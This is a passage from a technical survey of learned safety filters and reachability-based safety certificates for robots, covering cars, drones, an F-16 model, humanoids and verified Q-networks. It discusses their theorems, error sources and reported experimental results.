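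In these cases the weaker wording leaves out something the procedure has already established. Lin and Bansal's proof first bounds the share of states from which the policy fails, then uses $V^\mu \le V^*$ to get the stated result. The conformal theorem in their second paper keeps the stronger form. The same reasoning applies to the two successors, since both count failures of the derived policy.

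*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It certifies regions of a drone race with 12 state variables in two ways. For the global certificate, it draws 158 pairs of neighbouring states, runs the policy from the first state of each pair and replays the same actions from the second. The largest distance between the paired trajectories becomes a safety allowance for all states near a tested one. This shows that some sequence of actions keeps the drone safe when it starts from the neighbouring state, which is a statement about $V^*$. The policy might produce different actions there, and the global test never runs them, although the drone follows the policy throughout this region. The difference is probably small if the neighbouring states are close together.

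The local certificate does come from simulating the policy, starting at 158 states around a point on the edge of the global region, so it concerns $V^\mu$. Both certificates allow up to 10% of states to fail, because a lower limit would require more simulations than the drone's computer can run during flight. When the drone is outside both regions, as it was on 38% of the time steps, a planner without any guarantee steers it back.

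### The states a filter visits

Every simulation uses a model of the robot, so if the real tyres grip less than the simulated ones, $\delta$ is too low, and more samples do not help. Lin and Bansal, and Feng and colleagues, also leave disturbances to future work. Simulating a single pattern of gusts would test the policy against only that pattern. The gameplay filter has the same weakness because it tests its policy against only its learned adversary.

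Even with a perfect simulator, the failing share $p$ is measured over randomly drawn states, whereas the task policy keeps pushing the robot towards the threshold, as the planner did with the race car.

In the braking car example, with speeds up to 20 m/s and distances up to 60 metres, suppose the estimated $\delta$ is 8.8 metres instead of 10. The fallback fails from about 0.097% of the states above the threshold, so a certificate with $p = 0.1\%$ is correct. But if the task policy always drives at 20 m/s, the fallback takes over 48.8 metres from the wall and needs 50 to stop, so the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s every time. In practice, a round of 75,683 simulations without a failure would typically put $\delta$ within about 15 centimetres of the right value, and the car would still hit the wall at roughly 1 m/s.

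Feng and colleagues tested their race car with a filter that gradually corrects the task policy's actions. The car completed 30 runs of 25 seconds without a collision, whereas the task policy alone crashed in every run. This is good evidence for the filter, although zero collisions in 30 runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 10%. The certificate covers only one second under the derived policy, whereas each run lasted 25 seconds under a mixture of two policies. Tayal and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because their derived policy also does the task and no second controller steers the robot towards the threshold.

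A more direct remedy is to sample the states the filter produces. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) ran a filter with a threshold of zero on a simulated car overtaking on a two-lane road, and took one state from each of 10,000 runs. From each state they simulated the fallback and recorded how far the learned value exceeded the value the fallback achieved. This difference is again the sum of critic error and shortfall, but here harmless overestimates count too. They set the new threshold above about 94% of the recorded overestimates.

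They repeated this for five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, with 50 test runs each. The safety margin is ten times a distance, and the road is two units wide.

| Network | Threshold from the measured overestimates | Runs with a violation, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| Task policy alone | – | 23 |

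The networks with higher thresholds crashed more often, although a higher threshold should make a filter safer. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to the early handover. With a high threshold, the fallback takes over far from danger, in states it rarely encountered in training. Another, simpler explanation is that a large overestimate may just be a sign of a poor fallback, which no threshold can improve. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and most of the differences are small given 50 runs per network.

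Changing the threshold also changes which states the car visits, so the 10,000 calibration states no longer represent them exactly. Tabbara and colleagues therefore also run the finished system, task policy and filter together, from random starting states and count the failures. The share of safe starts follows the same Beta distribution as in Lin and Bansal's second paper. With two failures in 50 runs, for example, the true failure rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence, so a useful bound needs many more runs.

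This bound is on the behaviour of the whole system, which is what the user cares about, rather than on $V^*$ or $V^\mu$. It holds for only one task policy, so every other policy that uses the filter would need its own set of test runs.

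## A fighter jet and a humanoid: learning the value of the policy itself

Neural reachable tubes need a correction because the network approximates $V^*$ while the robot runs a policy that achieves less than $V^*$. A designer can avoid this mismatch by choosing the policy first and training a network to predict that policy's value instead of $V^*$. In 2023, So and colleagues did this to build a safety filter for a model of an F-16 fighter jet with 16 state variables. They used control barrier functions to prove that the method works with any policy, even a poor one.

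### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $B$ assigns a number to each state. The number is negative in every failure state, and wherever it is zero or more, some permitted action keeps it from falling too fast. If $f(x,u)$ is again the rate at which the state changes, the second condition is

$$\max_u \nabla B(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha(B(x)) \quad \text{wherever } B(x) \ge 0.$$

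Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. With $\alpha(B) = B$, for example, a value of 5 may fall by at most 5 per second, and a value of 0 may not fall at all. A robot that always obeys this limit never leaves the states with $B(x) \ge 0$. The filter therefore looks for the permitted action closest to the task policy's proposal that obeys it:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla B(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha(B(x))$$

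The filter that Oh and colleagues built for the Go2 applies the same rule one time step at a time.

Barrier functions are hard to find because motors and brakes have limits. For the car driving towards a wall, the distance $d$ is not a barrier function. When the car is one metre from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the distance falls by 10 metres per second whatever the driver does, because braking changes the speed and only later the distance. A common fix is to limit the speed to a fixed multiple of the distance. But a faster car must brake harder to stay within that limit, and above some speed its brakes aren't strong enough. For a point mass with limited acceleration, So and colleagues show that the only valid multiple is zero, which forbids any movement towards the wall.

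Earlier researchers trained networks to satisfy the two conditions at sampled states. A network can satisfy both perfectly with a tiny or empty safe set, so they also marked some states as safe in advance and penalised the network for rejecting them. If the marked set is too large, no barrier function fits it, and if it is too small, the filter becomes overcautious. Choosing the right set requires already knowing the safe set that the network is supposed to learn.

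### Why any policy will do

So and colleagues prove that the policy safety value $V^\mu$ is a control barrier function for every policy $\mu$ and every choice of $\alpha$. $V^\mu(x)$ is the lowest margin from now on, so it cannot exceed the present margin $g(x)$ and is negative in every failure state. $V^\mu$ also never falls while $\mu$ is in control, as we saw from its recursion for the braking car. The action $\mu(x)$ therefore keeps the rate of change of $V^\mu$ at zero or above, which satisfies the barrier condition wherever $V^\mu(x) \ge 0$.

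The braking car shows what the filter does with this. Its fallback brakes at 4 m/s², so $V^\mu = d - v^2/8$. When the car brakes at rate $b$, this value changes at the rate $v(b/4 - 1)$. With $\alpha(V) = V$, the filter requires

$$b \ \ge\ 4\left(1 - \frac{V^\mu}{v}\right).$$

At 10 m/s, the filter starts to brake 22.5 metres from the wall. At the same speed 17.5 metres away, it would require braking at 2 m/s², and it never requires more than the fallback's 4 m/s². The fallback never takes over. It only guarantees that an acceptable action exists, so the filter doesn't depend on an actor finding the best one.

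By a second theorem, the filtered robot stays safe from every state where $\mu$ would have kept it safe, whatever the task policy proposes. This follows from the first theorem, since the filter keeps the robot inside the safe set of $\mu$. The filtered robot may also stay safe from states where $\mu$ alone would fail.

Both results require the exact $V^\mu$ but hold however good or bad $\mu$ is. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a similar result for ordinary reinforcement learning, but it requires a nearly optimal policy. The robot earns a reward of 1 per step until it fails. With a discount of 0.99, a safe state has a value of 100 under the best policy, and a state from which failure within 100 steps is inevitable has a value of at most 63. Subtracting a threshold between the two gives a barrier function, which remains valid if the learned value is within about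 18 of the best policy's value. But if a policy crashes after 20 steps from a state where the best policy would stay safe, its value there is 18 instead of 100. The result therefore allows for moderate network errors, but not for a fallback policy that falls this far short of the best one.

### Learning the value from recorded trajectories

The training procedure is short. The program runs the policy $\mu$ in simulation and cuts the trajectories into pieces. From each piece it stores the first state $x_0$, the lowest margin along the way, and the last state $x_T$. It then trains a network $\hat V$ towards the target

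$$\hat V(x_0) \leftarrow \min\Big\{ \min_{0 \le s \le T} g(x_s),\ \hat V(x_T) \Big\}.$$

The inner minimum is the value at the worst moment in the recording, and the network's estimate is used for everything after the recording ends. The target contains no maximum over actions, and the actor doesn't change during training, so the critic is never trained against a changing policy.

As with $V^*$, any constant below every value of $g$ also satisfies this recursion. So and colleagues therefore train with a discounted value,

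$$V^\mu_\rho(x_0) = \min_{t \ge 0} \Big\{ \int_0^t \rho\, e^{-\rho s} g(x_s)\, ds + e^{-\rho t} g(x_t) \Big\},$$

which mixes the margin at each moment with an average of the margins before it. A very large rate $\rho$ makes the value equal to the present margin, and $\rho = 0$ gives $V^\mu$. For any rate above zero, the theorem no longer applies. Training starts with a small $\rho$, which keeps the network away from the useless constant, and lowers it gradually to zero.

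### Using the filtered controller as the next policy

Since the filtered controller is at least as safe as $\mu$, it can serve as the next policy. The program records its trajectories, learns its value, builds a new filter and repeats. This is policy iteration, a classical method in reinforcement learning.

The improvement comes from states where $\mu$ fails. At 11 metres and 10 m/s, the gentle fallback overshoots by 1.5 metres, so $V^\mu = -1.5$. A controller that raises this value as fast as possible brakes at the full 5 m/s² and stops one metre before the wall, so the value of a mediocre policy is enough to find a better one. The size of the filter's improvement depends on $\alpha$, which sets how fast the filter must raise a negative value.

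So and colleagues tested this on a point mass that had to stay within one metre of the origin with an acceleration of at most 1. After two rounds, the safe set covered almost all of the largest possible safe set. They have not proved that convergence is this fast for a minimum over time, although such a proof exists for sums of rewards under certain assumptions. With networks, a round can make the policy worse, because the second theorem assumes an exact value.

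### The F-16 and two quadcopters

The F-16 had to stay within altitude limits while a hostile task policy commanded it to dive nose-first into the ground. A simple controller set the throttle, which left the filter three inputs. So and colleagues compared their filter with several others:

- a network trained on the two barrier conditions with a pre-marked safe set
- a newer version of this method designed for limited actions
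- a hand-made barrier function that ignores the limits
- a planner that optimises a short trajectory at every step

Their filter protected a clearly larger region than the alternatives, but they show this only for a two-dimensional slice of the 16-dimensional state space and give no overall figure. Nobody can compute $V^*$ for this model on a grid, so we don't know how far the fallback falls short of optimal.

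In simulation, two quadcopters with 12 state variables in total had to stay within radio range of each other and avoid an obstacle that moved faster than they could. The initial policy flew in circles and ignored both requirements. After two rounds of policy iteration, the share of sampled states from which the system failed was close to zero, about 90% lower than with the next best method. So and colleagues then flew two real drones with a walking Spot robot as the moving obstacle. The filter kept the drones clear of the robot and within range of each other, but the paper reports no failure rate for this demonstration.

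So and colleagues stress that they cannot guarantee safety unless someone verifies that the trained network satisfies the barrier condition. They suggest doing this with neural-network verification software, sampling or statistical bounds, but they use none of these in their experiments. Learning $V^\mu$ removes the fallback shortfall from the sum of errors, but the network still differs from $V^\mu$, and the filter also uses the network's slope.

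Suppose the braking car's network underestimates the effect of speed by 20%, so it computes $d - v^2/10$, which happens to be $V^*$. At the edge of its safe set the filter requires 5 m/s², which the car can just manage, so this error does no harm. With an underestimate of 40%, the filter requires 6.7 m/s² at the edge, more than the car can manage, and a car that starts there hits the wall. With a mediocre policy, the filter can therefore tolerate some network error, because it can brake harder than the policy does. Nobody knows how much error it could tolerate on a fighter jet.

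The theorems also assume an exact model of the robot. According to So and colleagues, this is the main limitation of their method, although model errors caused no major problems in their drone flights.

### Computing the value during flight

A network that stores the value must be retrained whenever the robot, its motor limits or the obstacles change. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the network. At every decision, its filter simulates $\mu$ from the current state for $T$ seconds, takes the lowest margin as the value, and computes the value's slope by differentiating through the simulation. The gameplay filter for walking robots also simulates its fallback, but only to accept or reject an action, whereas this filter uses the value and its slope to adjust the action gradually.

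The simulation avoids network error but introduces an error by stopping at a finite horizon. Knoedler, So and colleagues prove that the finite-horizon value is still a barrier function if, from every state it rates as safe, the worst moment of the entire future falls within the horizon. Five seconds are enough for the braking car at up to 20 m/s, because the fallback always stops it within that time. For a simulated Segway, a 5-second horizon made the safe set too large and the filter failed. A 10-second horizon gave nearly the same safe set as a 30-second one.

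An older method, the backup control barrier function, avoids the horizon problem with a terminal set, like the one in the theory of the robust rollout. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the method starts from a small certified set and adds every state from which the backup policy reaches that set safely within $T$ seconds. The policy barrier function doesn't need a terminal set, but its horizon has to be long enough.

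Simulating in discrete time steps causes another error. The slope of the braking car's value with respect to speed is minus the time needed to stop. A simulation with steps of 0.1 seconds rounds this time to a multiple of 0.1, so the slope jumps as the speed changes and the filter computes the wrong correction. Knoedler, So and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the simulated margins and use its minimum. This removes the error completely for a point mass with constant braking.

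To handle disturbances, the filter simulates many random disturbance sequences, some drawn from the extremes of the permitted range, and keeps the worst result. This covers only the sampled disturbances, but it helped in practice. In tests on a small quadcopter, the filter ran on a laptop 100 times per second, with 64 disturbance sequences and a five-second horizon. It avoided the obstacle in all six flights. The version that did not simulate disturbances always hit the obstacle, and could be made safe only by carefully tuning $\alpha$.

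In simulated races with a one-fifth-scale car, a planner alone crashed at a rate of 0.80. The rate fell to 0.15 with a hand-made barrier function, 0.12 with a policy barrier function and 0.09 with its robust version. Most of the reduction therefore came from adding a barrier function of any kind.

*Sim2CBF* (Knoedler, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) extended the method to simulators that provide no slopes, a common limitation when simulating robots that touch objects. Its filter simulates a few candidate actions, each followed by the fallback, and interpolates between the resulting values. It then mixes in more of the fallback's action as the value approaches zero, using only the fallback's action at zero. On a robot arm, the filter stopped a remote operator from toppling a cereal box. It took 45 milliseconds per decision on average.

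They also compared a simulation-based filter with a trained barrier network on a simulated car steering around obstacles. Both filters worked inside a learned model of the camera images. The network was safe and successful in all 100 trials, the simulation-based filter in 95, and the unfiltered car in 45. They then changed the scene from two obstacles to one and retrained the image model and the safety margin, but not the barrier network. The network's success rate dropped to 11%, while the simulation-based filter reached 94%. In the original scene, the network intervened less than the simulation-based filter, which they attribute partly to the better fallback policy used in the network's training.

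### What a poor policy costs

If $V^\mu$ is accurate, a poor fallback makes the filter restrictive rather than unsafe, as the braking car showed. Policy iteration can produce a better fallback, but sometimes no single policy is good enough. A car facing an obstacle may be able to swerve when it is too late to brake, or brake when there is no room to swerve.

Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, therefore simulate several fallback policies at every decision. If $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ are the policies, the value is

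$$V(x) = \max_i V^{\mu_i}(x),$$

and the states that at least one policy can keep safe count as safe. Their main test is a simulated hospital corridor, where stretchers as wide as the usable corridor approach at 3 m/s and the robot moves at 2.85 m/s at most. Stopping leaves the robot in the way, and it cannot outrun the stretchers, so it has to slip into a side room. The policy barrier function with one fallback, which retraced the robot's route, succeeded in none of 100 trials. The library, which included policies for entering nearby rooms, succeeded in 86.

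The comparison favours the library because the single-policy filter could not enter a room. But a choice of fallback policies was not enough for success, since two other filters that had one succeeded in only 0 and 1 of the trials. One of these two used the same simulations as the successful filter but chose the policy that required the smallest change to the current action. The successful filter chose the policy that left the largest range of permitted actions, which kept more options open for the next decision.

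The library also failed in 14 trials, 12 of them because of a collision or because the filter found no permitted action. Each simulation covered only 7.2 seconds. Kim and colleagues get a permanent guarantee only if each policy in the library leads to a terminal set and the robot and its surroundings do not change.

### Learning the value of a humanoid's policy

A network is cheaper to run than these simulations, and Chen and colleagues train one to estimate $V^\mu$ for a given walking policy of the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 37 joints in their simulations. One-step updates are slow here because, as with the braking car, they carry information about a failure back by only one step at a time. Their method, λ-Reachability, looks a random number of steps $n$ ahead, averaging 100 when its parameter $\lambda$ is 0.99. The training target is

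$$y_t = \min\{\, g(x_t), \dots, g(x_{t+n-1}),\ b \,\},$$

where $b$ is the network's estimate for the state after $n$ steps. With a probability that grows with $n$, the program ignores $b$ and uses only the recorded margins. Relying less on its own estimates makes learning stable. With the settings in the experiments, each ideal update roughly halves the remaining error, compared with a reduction of 1% for the one-step equation with a discount of 0.99.

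Ignoring the estimate also makes the value optimistic, because failures after the recorded steps are not counted. In the earlier toy example, the one-step equation with a discount of 0.99 rated the state as safe when the unavoidable crash was 69 or more steps away. With λ-Reachability and no cap on the horizon, this error occurs only when the crash is at least 167 steps away, and it disappears as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

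Chen and colleagues tested three tasks: walking on flat ground, walking over slopes and stairs, and walking while balls fly at the robot. Each episode started with a disturbance that pushed the robot towards failure. The table gives the false-safe rate, which here is how often the network rated a state as safe when that state led to a violation. The last column is for a network trained on the complete outcomes, which they treat as an upper limit.

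| Task | λ-Reachability | One-step learning | Trained on full outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.2% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Slopes and stairs, simulated | 6.5% | 59.7% | 2.7% |
| Flying balls, simulated | 6.1% | 60.5% | 2.1% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 20.3% | 45.2% | 19.9% |
| Flying balls, real robot | 30.5% | 72.2% | 23.2% |

On flat simulated ground, the mean squared error of the value was 0.09, compared with 1.04 for one-step learning. With the flying balls, the errors were 0.13 and 0.18, so the one-step network often estimated the margin nearly correctly but got its sign wrong.

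The one-step method had little chance of doing well in simulation because training lasted only 2,000 updates. Every ten updates, the copy of the network that supplies the targets moved 5% of the way to the current network. This amounts to about ten full refreshes, enough to carry information about a fall back by roughly ten time steps. Longer training would probably narrow the gap. The networks trained longer on the real robot, but there λ-Reachability also had extra training terms that the one-step method lacked.

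The real robot is the more important test, and even the better method missed a fifth to a third of the dangerous states on it. On flat ground, a shorter horizon with $\lambda = 0.5$ gave the lowest miss rate, 18.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make distant events hard to predict, which reduces accuracy more for a network trained to predict far ahead.

All these rates depend on Chen and colleagues' assumption that a robot that is safe at the end of a recording stays safe forever. They concede that this may not hold and that the labels can then be biased. A robot that begins to stumble in the last half second counts as safe, which hides some errors.

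The network evaluates the walking policy and does not produce actions, so Chen and colleagues offer it as a component for other methods. A filter instead needs the value of the policy that takes over. If the walking policy is about to fall but a separate stopping policy could still prevent it, this network gives a warning but cannot evaluate whether the stopping policy would succeed.

### The value of an emergency stop

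Two groups have trained networks to answer that question for the G1 humanoid. Cutting a humanoid's power makes it fall, so an emergency stop has to hand control to a policy that brings the robot to a stable stance. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) took states from a task in which the robot fetches an object from a cart, ran a fixed stopping policy from each in simulation, and trained a network on the outcomes. They concentrated the simulations where the network made the most mistakes.

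With 7,339 simulated stops, the network recognised 87.9% of the states from which the stop fails and 94.3% of those from which it succeeds. Uniform sampling needed 12,564 stops for a similar result. In a separate test, a stricter threshold let the network recognise 99.4% of the failures, but it also classified as failures 38% of the states from which the robot could have stopped. The value also depends on floor friction. With more friction than in training, the robot tended to trip while stopping, and the network recognised only 74.7% of the failures instead of 88.8%.

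In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping policy together with two networks. One estimates the probability that this policy will stop the robot without a fall, and the other learns a reach–avoid value. The robot attempts the stop only if both networks have predicted a safe stop from each of the last five states. Otherwise its joints go into a damping mode that softens the fall.

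The stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement that it had not seen in training. In a different test, with states similar to those in training, the two networks wrongly approved 31 of 797 failures (3.89%). On the human movements, at a threshold that accepts 95% of the successful stops, each network alone wrongly approved about 14 to 15% of the failures.

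Their results complicate the advice to freeze the policy before the critic's final training. In a second training run, networks trained alongside the changing policy wrongly approved 2.8% of failures at a fixed acceptance rate, while networks trained afterwards on the finished policy approved 6.2%. Perhaps the changing policy visited a wider range of states, including more falls, and this outweighed the benefit of evaluating the finished policy.

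On the real robot, Long and colleagues triggered the stop 30 times in each of five movements. The robot failed 28 times in the movement that the reach–avoid network had rated most dangerous, and one to three times in each of the three it had rated safest. The researchers did not record the robot's posture but inferred falls from the output of the two networks, so any fall that both networks missed would not be counted.

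## Four small control problems: proving the critic and its policy safe together

Simulated tests like those for the neural reachable tubes and the humanoid stop cover many states but never all of them, so they can miss states that fail. If the networks are small enough, a solver can check every state at once. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* for a safety critic on four small control problems. Their proof also included a second network that supplies the safe actions.

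### Two conditions on the critic

Call an action $u$ accepted in state $x$ if $Q(x,u) \ge 0$. Li and colleagues require two things of the critic (they use the opposite sign):

1. If $Q(x,u) \ge 0$, then $g(x) \ge 0$.
2. If $Q(x,u) \ge 0$, then some action $u'$ satisfies $Q(f(x,u),u') \ge 0$.

A robot that takes only accepted actions is then safe forever, because the first condition ensures that its current state is not a failure and the second ensures that its next state also has an accepted action. The critic only has to satisfy these two conditions, which don't involve $V^*$, so it may have been trained on a discounted equation and may be quite inaccurate.

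The second condition allows a fallback shortfall because it requires only that a good action exists. For the braking car, a perfect critic, $Q(x,u) = \min\{g(x), V^*(f(x,u))\}$, meets both conditions because braking at 5 m/s² is always available. But the car still hits the wall if its fallback brakes at only 4 m/s². When the fallback takes over, the critic would reject its action too, but the filter applies it anyway because it has no other action to use.

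### A policy as the witness

Checking the second condition directly is difficult. For every accepted action, the solver would have to search through all possible next actions, which puts one optimisation problem inside another. Li and colleagues instead train a policy network $\pi$ to choose the action that the critic rates highest, and check a stronger condition:

$$Q(x,u) \ge 0 \ \Rightarrow\ Q(x', \pi(x')) \ge 0, \qquad x' = f(x,u), \quad \text{for all } x, u.$$

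The solver now only has to look for one pair $(x,u)$ that violates this statement. If no such pair exists, $\pi(x')$ is the action that the second condition asks for, since

$$\max_{u'} Q(x',u') \ \ge\ Q(x',\pi(x')) \ \ge\ 0.$$

A poor $\pi$ can make a good critic fail the check, but it cannot make a bad critic pass. In the car example, the perfect critic passes when $\pi$ brakes at 5 m/s² and fails when $\pi$ brakes at 4 m/s². A critic built on the gentler policy's own value, $d - v^2/8$, does pass with that policy.

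Suppose the filter uses $\pi$ as its fallback, and the robot's last action was accepted. If the critic accepts the task policy's next proposal, the filter passes it. If not, the filter applies $\pi(x)$, and the solver has already proved that the critic accepts $\pi(x)$ in every state that follows an accepted action. So the robot takes only accepted actions. At startup there is no previous action, so the filter has to check once that $Q(x,\pi(x)) \ge 0$.

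The argument fails if the filter uses a different fallback $\mu$, because no one has proved that the critic accepts $\mu(x)$. A designer who prefers $\mu$, perhaps for smoother motion, could still use it safely by evaluating $Q(x,\mu(x))$ at run time and switching to $\pi$ whenever it is negative. Li and colleagues define the set of accepted actions but not how a filter should choose among them, and their experiments measure the size of the safe set without running a filter.

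An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), fixes a policy $\pi$, trains a value network $\hat V$ for it, and proves that $\hat V(x) \ge 0$ implies $\hat V(f(x,\pi(x))) \ge 0$. Its filter then uses the same $\pi$ as the fallback. Because $\hat V$ takes only a state, the filter needs a model of the robot at run time to predict where the task policy's action leads. To avoid needing this model, Li and colleagues moved to a critic that takes the action as an input.

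### From a trained critic to a proof

Li and colleagues first trained the critic on the discounted recursion for an existing policy. On all four problems, the resulting critic rated some dangerous states as safe.

Next, they search for pairs that violate either condition and retrain the critic on them. Most violations lie at the edge of the accepted region, where an ordinary gradient search tends to get stuck, so they use a search by Yang and colleagues that turns and follows the edge. They test the second condition quickly with interval arithmetic, which gives an upper bound on the critic's output over all actions in one calculation. If this bound is negative, the state has no accepted action. Retraining lowers the critic's value for the action that led to that state and raises its values in the state.

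When the search finds no more violations, they fit $\pi$ to the retrained critic and pass both networks to the solver. The solver can handle them because each hidden unit computes $z = \max(v, 0)$ from its input $v$. If $l \le v \le h$ with $l < 0 < h$, this is equivalent to

$$z \ge v, \quad z \ge 0, \quad z \le v - l(1-\delta), \quad z \le h\,\delta, \quad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

These constraints force $z = v$ when $\delta = 1$ and $z = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. The whole network becomes a mixed-integer program, a list of linear constraints with one yes-or-no variable per unit. The solver fixes some of these variables, calculates whether a violation is still possible, and if not, discards every combination that shares those values. It ends by either finding a violating pair, which goes back into the training data, or proving that none exists.

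### Why the safe set shrinks

A critic that rejects every action satisfies both conditions, because they apply only to accepted actions. Retraining on violations pushes the critic toward rejecting everything. Yang and colleagues suggest this happens because the training loss for the second condition depends only on the difference between the values of the current and next states, so training can reduce the loss while both values fall. They counter this by raising the value of harmless states just outside the safe set if the policy enters the set from them in one step.

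Li and colleagues change the network. In the braking car, braking at rate $b$ changes $V^*$ at the rate $v(b/5 - 1)$, so the effect of the action is proportional to the speed. The value functions of many robots contain such a product of state and action, which an ordinary network has to approximate with flat segments. The product-form network computes it directly. One branch turns the state into eight numbers, a second turns the state and the action into eight more, and the critic outputs the sum of the eight pairwise products. This adds a quadratic constraint, which generally makes the solver's task harder.

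The networks for the four test problems take three to six inputs, counting state and action together. The double integrator is a point on a line whose controller sets its acceleration, like the braking car. The second problem puts the same kind of point in a plane with a round obstacle. The others are a wheeled vehicle (the unicycle) and a robot arm with two joints. The table gives the size of the safe set after retraining and after the solver had proved both conditions. Li and colleagues don't define the unit, which is probably a share of all sampled states or state–action pairs.

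| Problem | Ordinary network, retrained | Ordinary network, proved | Product form, retrained | Product form, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0.058 | 0 | 0.785 | 0.529 |
| Double integrator in a plane | 0.038 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.472 |
| Unicycle | 0 | 0 | 0.768 | 0.690 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 0 | 0.664 | 0.496 |

The ordinary network ended with an empty safe set on every problem. The product-form network kept a useful one, but the last stage removed 10% to 33% of it. On the double integrator, where Li and colleagues also computed the exact safe set, the proved set is visibly smaller than the exact one.

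They report 2,560 parameters for the product-form network and 6,144 for the ordinary one. The second number does not fit their description of two hidden layers of 32 units each, which would have only about 1,200 to 1,300 parameters. If the ordinary network was really that small, it may have failed partly because of its size.

Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, repeated the double-integrator experiment and got a different result. Their ordinary network, with a single hidden layer of 64 units, kept a non-empty safe set under Li and colleagues' procedure after 444 rounds of retraining. They suspect their training settings differed from those of Li and colleagues, who did not publish theirs. So the product form isn't essential on the easiest of the four problems. Nobody has repeated the test on the other three.

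Chung and Kousik also found a reason for some of the shrinkage. When the solver returns a violation of the second condition, the critic may be fine and $\pi$ may simply have chosen badly, as with the 4 m/s² witness for the perfect critic. The original procedure retrains the critic regardless, so the safe set loses states that belong in it. Their version first calculates the best action in that one state exactly. If the critic accepts that action, they retrain $\pi$ and leave the critic alone. This produced a safe set three times as large in 113 rounds. (They suspect false alarms in the interval-arithmetic step too, but an upper bound used as Li and colleagues describe cannot cause any.)

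The same paper describes a controller that needs no fixed fallback. For a given state, the actions that an ordinary network of this kind accepts form a collection of regions with flat sides, and the controller moves its proposed action into one of them. It can therefore find the action that the second condition guarantees exists, whatever $\pi$ does. Chung and Kousik ran it from 3,000 starting states for ten time steps each. No run left the safe set when the critic had passed the solver's check, but about 20 runs violated the safety constraint with the original, unproved critic.

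Chung and Kousik criticise earlier proofs for being tied to one policy. This is true of Yang and colleagues' method, but Li and colleagues' proof covers any controller that takes only accepted actions. Chung and Kousik's own controller stayed safe on a critic trained with Li and colleagues' method. However, finding the accepted actions exactly takes a lot of computation. Even for the double integrator, the controller had to handle thousands of separate regions.

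### Certifying the value instead

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove something about a value network $\hat V(x,t)$ trained in the style of DeepReach. They write the equation for the best achievable value as

$$\partial_t V^* + \min\{0,\ \max_u \nabla V^* \cdot f(x,u)\} = 0, \qquad V^*(x,T) = g(x).$$

A solver proves that at the final time $\hat V$ differs from $g$ by at most $\varepsilon_1$, and that the left-hand side, with $\hat V$ in place of $V^*$, is never further than $\varepsilon_2$ from zero. It covers every state in a chosen region and every time up to $T$. They then derive

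$$|\hat V(x,t) - V^*(x,t)| \ \le\ \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t),$$

so the error is at most the error at the end plus $\varepsilon_2$ for each remaining second.

For a double integrator with a horizon of one second and a network of 16 neurons, they proved in 23 minutes that the total error is at most 0.3. Tightening the bound to 0.243 took one more round of training and over two hours of solver time, and their network could not reach 0.219. An error of 0.243 is large here because the minimum of $g$ is −0.5.

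Their theorem concerns only $V^*$, so if $\hat V(x,0)$ exceeds the error bound, we know that some controller can avoid failure for $T$ seconds, but not which one. As the braking car showed, an accurate value does not guarantee a good policy.

However, the solver has checked more than the accuracy of the value. The equation contains the slope $\nabla \hat V$, and the slope determines the policy $\mu$ that DeepReach derives from the network. Solanki and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it takes only a short calculation. While $\mu$ is in control, the learned value changes at the rate

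$$\partial_t \hat V + \max_u \nabla \hat V \cdot f \ \ge\ \partial_t \hat V + \min\{0,\ \max_u \nabla \hat V \cdot f\} \ \ge\ -\varepsilon_2,$$

so it falls by at most $\varepsilon_2$ per second. For a fixed state, $\partial_t \hat V$ is also at least $-\varepsilon_2$, because the minimum in the equation is never positive. At any time $\tau$, the learned value therefore exceeds the present margin by at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2(T-\tau)$. Adding up the two effects gives

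$$V^\mu(x) \ \ge\ \hat V(x,0) - (\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 T).$$

A state whose learned value exceeds the error bound is therefore safe under the derived policy too, and the fallback shortfall is at most twice the bound. This guarantee holds for $T$ seconds, provided the robot stays inside the region the solver checked and $\mu$ picks the maximising action exactly and without delay. It does not cover a separately trained actor.

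The calculation uses only the side of the bound on the equation that stops the learned value from being too optimistic. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network to err on the cautious side for a similar reason, although the training does not prove that the network does so.

*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for bringing a system to rest at minimum cost. If the error in the equation is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the running cost in every state, the learned value is within that fraction of the true one, and the derived controller costs at most a fraction $2\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ more than the best, or 22% more when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Liu measures the error relative to the cost because a constant error, however small, can add up without limit over unlimited time. The bound by Solanki and colleagues grows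 with time in this way. Over ten seconds instead of one, the same $\varepsilon_2$ would allow an error of about 2.3, making the bound useless for their example.

### A proof about a model

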